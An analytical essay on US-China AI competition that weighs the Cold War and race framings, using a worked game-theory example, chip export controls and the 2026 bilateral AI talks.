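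The reply is even weaker when it consists only of calling China a hypocrite. In February 2019, a columnist in The Washington Times (2019) responded to Chinese warnings about an AI arms race with "America shouldn't be fooled", citing the 2017 plan and China's record on the environment. China may well have been insincere, but its warning could still be right. Likewise, the Communist Party's ownership of China Daily does not make the newspaper's accusation false.

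The same rule applies to Schmidt. In *The Bridge Builder*, a profile for The Wire China, Northrop (2022) reported critics' concern that Schmidt was shaping AI policy while investing in AI and defense companies. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, says that he warned officials about China "in stark, Cold War-style terms" while meeting prominent figures in China's AI industry. These are reasons to check his advice carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

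Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, offer some evidence for the Chinese side in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (2022), which compares word use in American and Chinese policy documents. They found 205 mentions of China in the Final Report and called its rhetoric "explicitly competitive". Only one of the four national Chinese documents they studied mentioned America. That document, a paper on technical standards, did so eight times, usually alongside the European Union or Japan. But Congress had asked the commission about national security and technological advantage, so its report would naturally name rivals more often than a standards paper. A country can also aim to overtake the world leader without naming it in its policy documents.

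### Americans who agreed

Klare wrote in The Nation that if the Final Report had "a Cold War ring to it, that's hardly accidental". He compared its warnings about Chinese AI to earlier claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. He also pointed to the commission's proposal for a second National Defense Education Act. Congress had passed the first to train more Americans in science, mathematics and foreign languages after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. He likened closer vetting of Chinese students and scholars to the Cold War "witch hunt" for Soviet sympathizers on American campuses. China Daily had used the same phrase that month, but Klare did not cite it.

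The education act is his best evidence, since the commissioners cited the Cold War law and explained that fear of falling behind had produced it. But this shows where they looked for models, and paying students to learn mathematics harms nobody in China. Some of his predictions went well beyond the commission's recommendations. He wrote that scholars with "even the slightest connection to China" would be forced out of universities, though he acknowledged that the commission opposed cutting all scientific links.

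In his article for the Arms Control Association, Klare attributed the January draft's "distinct Cold War character" to how far it treated AI as the deciding factor in future wars. He also reported that arms control experts had met commission representatives in November 2020 and asked for human control over nuclear decisions and for talks with Russia and China about the danger of escalation. He found all their recommendations in the commission's report in some form, so the commission borrowed from the Cold War's arms control as well as its arms races.

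Other critics focused on the idea of a race. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Stanford who publishes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told Northrop that there was an incentive to "trump up" China's abilities and that the United States had "an enduring lead". He also doubted that AI would greatly affect security or the economy within a decade. That doubt now looks wrong. The United States is still ahead, but Schmidt now puts its lead at about six months.

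Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Northrop that the race metaphor was incoherent because runners in a race are heading for the same place. He said Americans could not call China's use of AI something no democracy should do and also say they were racing China. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, replied that the competition was ultimately about values and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical AI. His reply answers Sherman's objection, because countries can race to build the same technology and use it differently, but it makes the accusation about ideological blocs harder to deny.

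The British columnist John Naughton also criticized the report. Chinese state media made use of American criticism. In December 2022 Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine, cited the American technology site Protocol for the claim that Schmidt had looked to the Cold War for inspiration. The claim had some basis. Northrop reported that the private organization Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work was inspired by a study group that Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller had set up in the 1950s in response to the Cold War.

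### Americans who accepted the label

Some Americans were comfortable with the Cold War comparison before the commission had recommended anything. A commentary from about 2019 on the Hoover Institution's website argued that the United States and China might avoid a hot war but were "on track for a cold one", and listed AI among the technologies they were fighting over.

Herman went further in 2024 with an essay that the show notes for Commentary's *China's AI Colossus* (2024) list as "China and Artificial Intelligence: The Cold War We're Not Fighting". He considered China more dangerous than the Soviet Union, which had also wanted to remake the world but lacked the scientific and economic means. He dismissed hopes for international limits on AI, including those Schmidt and Kissinger had expressed in their joint book, and called for a national strategy to advance American "AI supremacy".

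Herman did not discuss the commission, so his essay is not evidence of what its members believed. His position avoids the tension in Schmidt's, since someone who wants supremacy need not explain why a permanent lead is compatible with friendly competition. But it depends on his claim that all of China's AI research serves the single aim of "global hegemony", and his own evidence contradicts this. He cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add more than $600 billion a year to China's economy through cars, manufacturing, software and health care. China would have reason to want that money even if it had no ambitions abroad.

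## Whether talk of an AI race makes a race more likely

The "Cold War mentality" charge concerns more than the tone of one American report if calling AI development a race changes what governments do. Suppose American leaders say they must win. Chinese leaders expect the United States to race, so they speed up their own work. Americans see this and conclude that they were right to race. Talk of a race has then helped cause one, even if both governments would have preferred a slower pace.

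In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that race rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announced aim of leading the world in AI. Talk of a race may therefore be a cause of racing, a result of it, or both. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the "AI arms race" narrative misjudges the risks of AI and creates new ones. Two years later, researchers at the same think tank praised the Final Report.

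### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between racing and restraint, which means developing AI more slowly and testing it more. The invented payoffs below give the American result first, then the Chinese one, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

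The Americans do not know what China will do, so let *p* be the probability they assign to Chinese restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to them on average, because they get 4 if China also restrains and nothing if it races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

If the Americans put *p*, the probability that China holds back, at 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. Then Chinese leaders start talking about winning, and the American estimate drops to 0.5. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the Americans race. China's best reply is to race too, since that gives it 2 instead of 0. Each country ends up with 2 when it could have had 4, although China may have intended to hold back all along.

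The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Each country does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so neither friendly nor hostile talk changes its choice.

Critics of race framing assume the first set of payoffs, which game theorists call a stag hunt, while its defenders assume the second, a prisoner's dilemma. Neither game is zero-sum, because in both the two countries together get 8 if they hold back and only 4 if they both race. So someone can favor racing without believing that China's every gain is America's loss.

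The commission compared automated nuclear launch to a prisoner's dilemma, but its hope that public pledges would help fits the stag hunt better, where each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to automate however much it trusts the other, and pledges alone cannot remove that temptation. So on nuclear weapons, the commissioners accepted the critics' main premise that what one government says can change what another does.

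Talk can also change how large the prize for racing alone appears. If that prize is 3.5, restraint makes sense only when *p* is at least 0.8, and if it is 4, only when the other side is certain to restrain. A government can therefore decide to race without learning anything new about its rival, because it has come to believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others. If that belief is true, the country was already in the second game, but if it is false, the country has given up the benefits of restraint for a prize that does not exist.

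### Who promoted the race

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war", along with major policy documents that used the phrase. It traces the phrase to an October 2018 Wired article. Critics in this literature argued that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology companies and military contractors, and does harm, including by becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some described a loop in which each country treats AI as more of a security threat because the other does.

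The review shows that many scholars take the loop seriously, but it does not test whether the loop exists. One study it covers gives a domestic explanation for the Chinese side of the loop, which is that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies and the public. It could do that without prompting from Washington. He and Heeks suggest that Chinese complaints about "cold war mentality" have probably helped popularize the "AI cold war" narrative those complaints condemn.

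The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has focused on the people who use the argument. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes technology companies and security officials citing Chinese competition to resist antitrust and privacy laws and to win public money for AI. In 2018 a news photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Former senior defense officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

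AI Now places the commission in this history, partly because Schmidt went on to chair its private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which favored "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI. But the commission does not fit the pattern neatly because, as AI Now acknowledges, the commission's Final Report called the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies a threat to American competitiveness, a view unlikely to serve those companies' interests. President Biden also rejected the argument against antitrust enforcement in July 2021, when he ordered his administration to promote competition and said that tolerating monopolies at home was no answer to foreign ones.

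Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, recounts how Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

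The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, two research groups that the article lists among the influences on the Biden administration's chip policy. Like Schmidt's investments, this funding is a reason to check the evidence, much of which is public.

The record best supports a more direct route from talk to racing than the one in the example. If fear of China persuades legislators to drop a safety requirement, American companies can move faster and test less, whether or not anyone in Beijing pays attention. The evidence that American talk changes Chinese behavior is much weaker. The most direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a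 race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The remark fits what the theory predicts, but it comes from only one person.

### What China is aiming for

The right value of *p* depends on what Chinese leaders want. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". In his account, they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Chinese companies concentrate on cheaper, more efficient models, on getting people to adopt them, and on robots and other physical products.

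Chinese planning documents support him. China's main plan for putting AI to use, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. Investment is also far lower than in the United States. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. American officials who believe the Chinese state is racing to build AGI have probably set *p* too low.

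But China may be holding back because it lacks the means to race. Chan attributes its priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories. China's current behavior is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with more chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about achieving AGI.

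A country can also build something dangerous without aiming for AGI. A model that writes good software for hospitals can help someone attack a hospital's network. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

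### The case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer, authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share the economic benefits or face an alliance with a stronger, AI-equipped military. The proposal resembles the coalition of democracies in the Final Report, but its members would have more to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further that year, writing that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China.

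These arguments support the second set of payoffs. If they are right, quieter language in Washington would not have slowed anyone down, and a United States that held back would have risked the worst result in the table. To rebut them, critics have to show that coming first is worth less than Amodei and Aschenbrenner think, or that agreements could make racing alone less attractive, not just that companies profit from race talk.

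China's progress since 2021 gives the defenders some support, because it shows that the commissioners were right to treat China as a serious competitor. By April 2026, according to Chan, the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones, and developers were downloading Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Futurism, citing Stanford University's annual survey for 2026, reported that China also led the world in AI research publications.

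The same progress makes a long American lead look harder to achieve. Chinese laboratories stayed close despite the chip restrictions, helped by more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models. A lead of a few months is worth much less than lasting dominance, unless it is enough to make the lead permanent, as Schmidt has suggested it might be. The disagreement over race framing depends heavily on whether a short lead can become permanent, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

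Chan rejects the idea that Beijing is racing to AGI but still wants the United States to keep its lead. He told the committee that export controls protect national security when the government uses them selectively, and that the United States should put most of its effort into developing AI at home. His position shows that a government can try to stay ahead without describing the competition as a race to a single goal.

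### From words to chip controls

The strongest evidence that one country sped up in response to the other concerns chips. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades and set ambitious targets in 2014. According to Chan, American restrictions then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and blocked the sale of the most advanced lithography machines to China. The Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and more chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. The American company Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold there in 2025.

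Chan concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. The critics fear this pattern, but China was responding to the controls themselves. It would have had the same reason to build its own chips if American officials had imposed them without using the word "race".

Talk of a race could still have mattered earlier, by persuading Washington to impose the controls. The commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, Wired credited Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and other officials with the key work on the 2022 rules. So the commission probably had some influence. But the first restrictions on lithography machines came before its Final Report, and officials had other reasons for the later restrictions, including China's military plans. Nobody can test what the two governments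 would have done with the same technology but less talk of winning.

The alarm began before the commission existed, when American technology and defense circles reacted to China's 2017 AI plan. Schmidt, too, took China's stated ambitions at face value. The American reaction is probably the best-documented case of one country treating the other's words as intent, though the commission can be criticized for adding to the alarm. The critics' argument that talk of a race makes one more likely also applies to Beijing's slogans about leadership, which Chinese state media do not mention when they accuse Americans of a Cold War mentality.

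### Talking while competing

Some of the people who talked most about winning have also warned against provoking China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later Wang, Schmidt and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a US crash program to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argued that such a program would push rivals such as China toward hostile countermeasures, possibly including sabotage. In July Schmidt told an AI conference in Shanghai that the two countries shared an interest in keeping the technology under human control. He still wants the United States to win, but he now treats Beijing's reaction as one of the drawbacks of trying.

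The AI safety talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in Beijing in May 2026 resemble the dialogue the commission had proposed in 2021. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials defended the talks as being in the national interest because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. In the terms of the example, talks give each side better evidence for estimating *p* than the other's speeches do.

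Negotiators discussed AI again in September, alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that week, the two presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements gave the dialogue different names, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November".

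Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what critics of race framing have asked for. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

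On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers can rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition would not affect that agreement. In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back.

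The two governments negotiated despite the race talk, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. The talk may still have limited what they could agree on. A pledge about military decisions leaves both countries free to build more powerful models as fast as they can. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by late November how the pledge would work. It is also unconfirmed whether the dialogue held its promised November session separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
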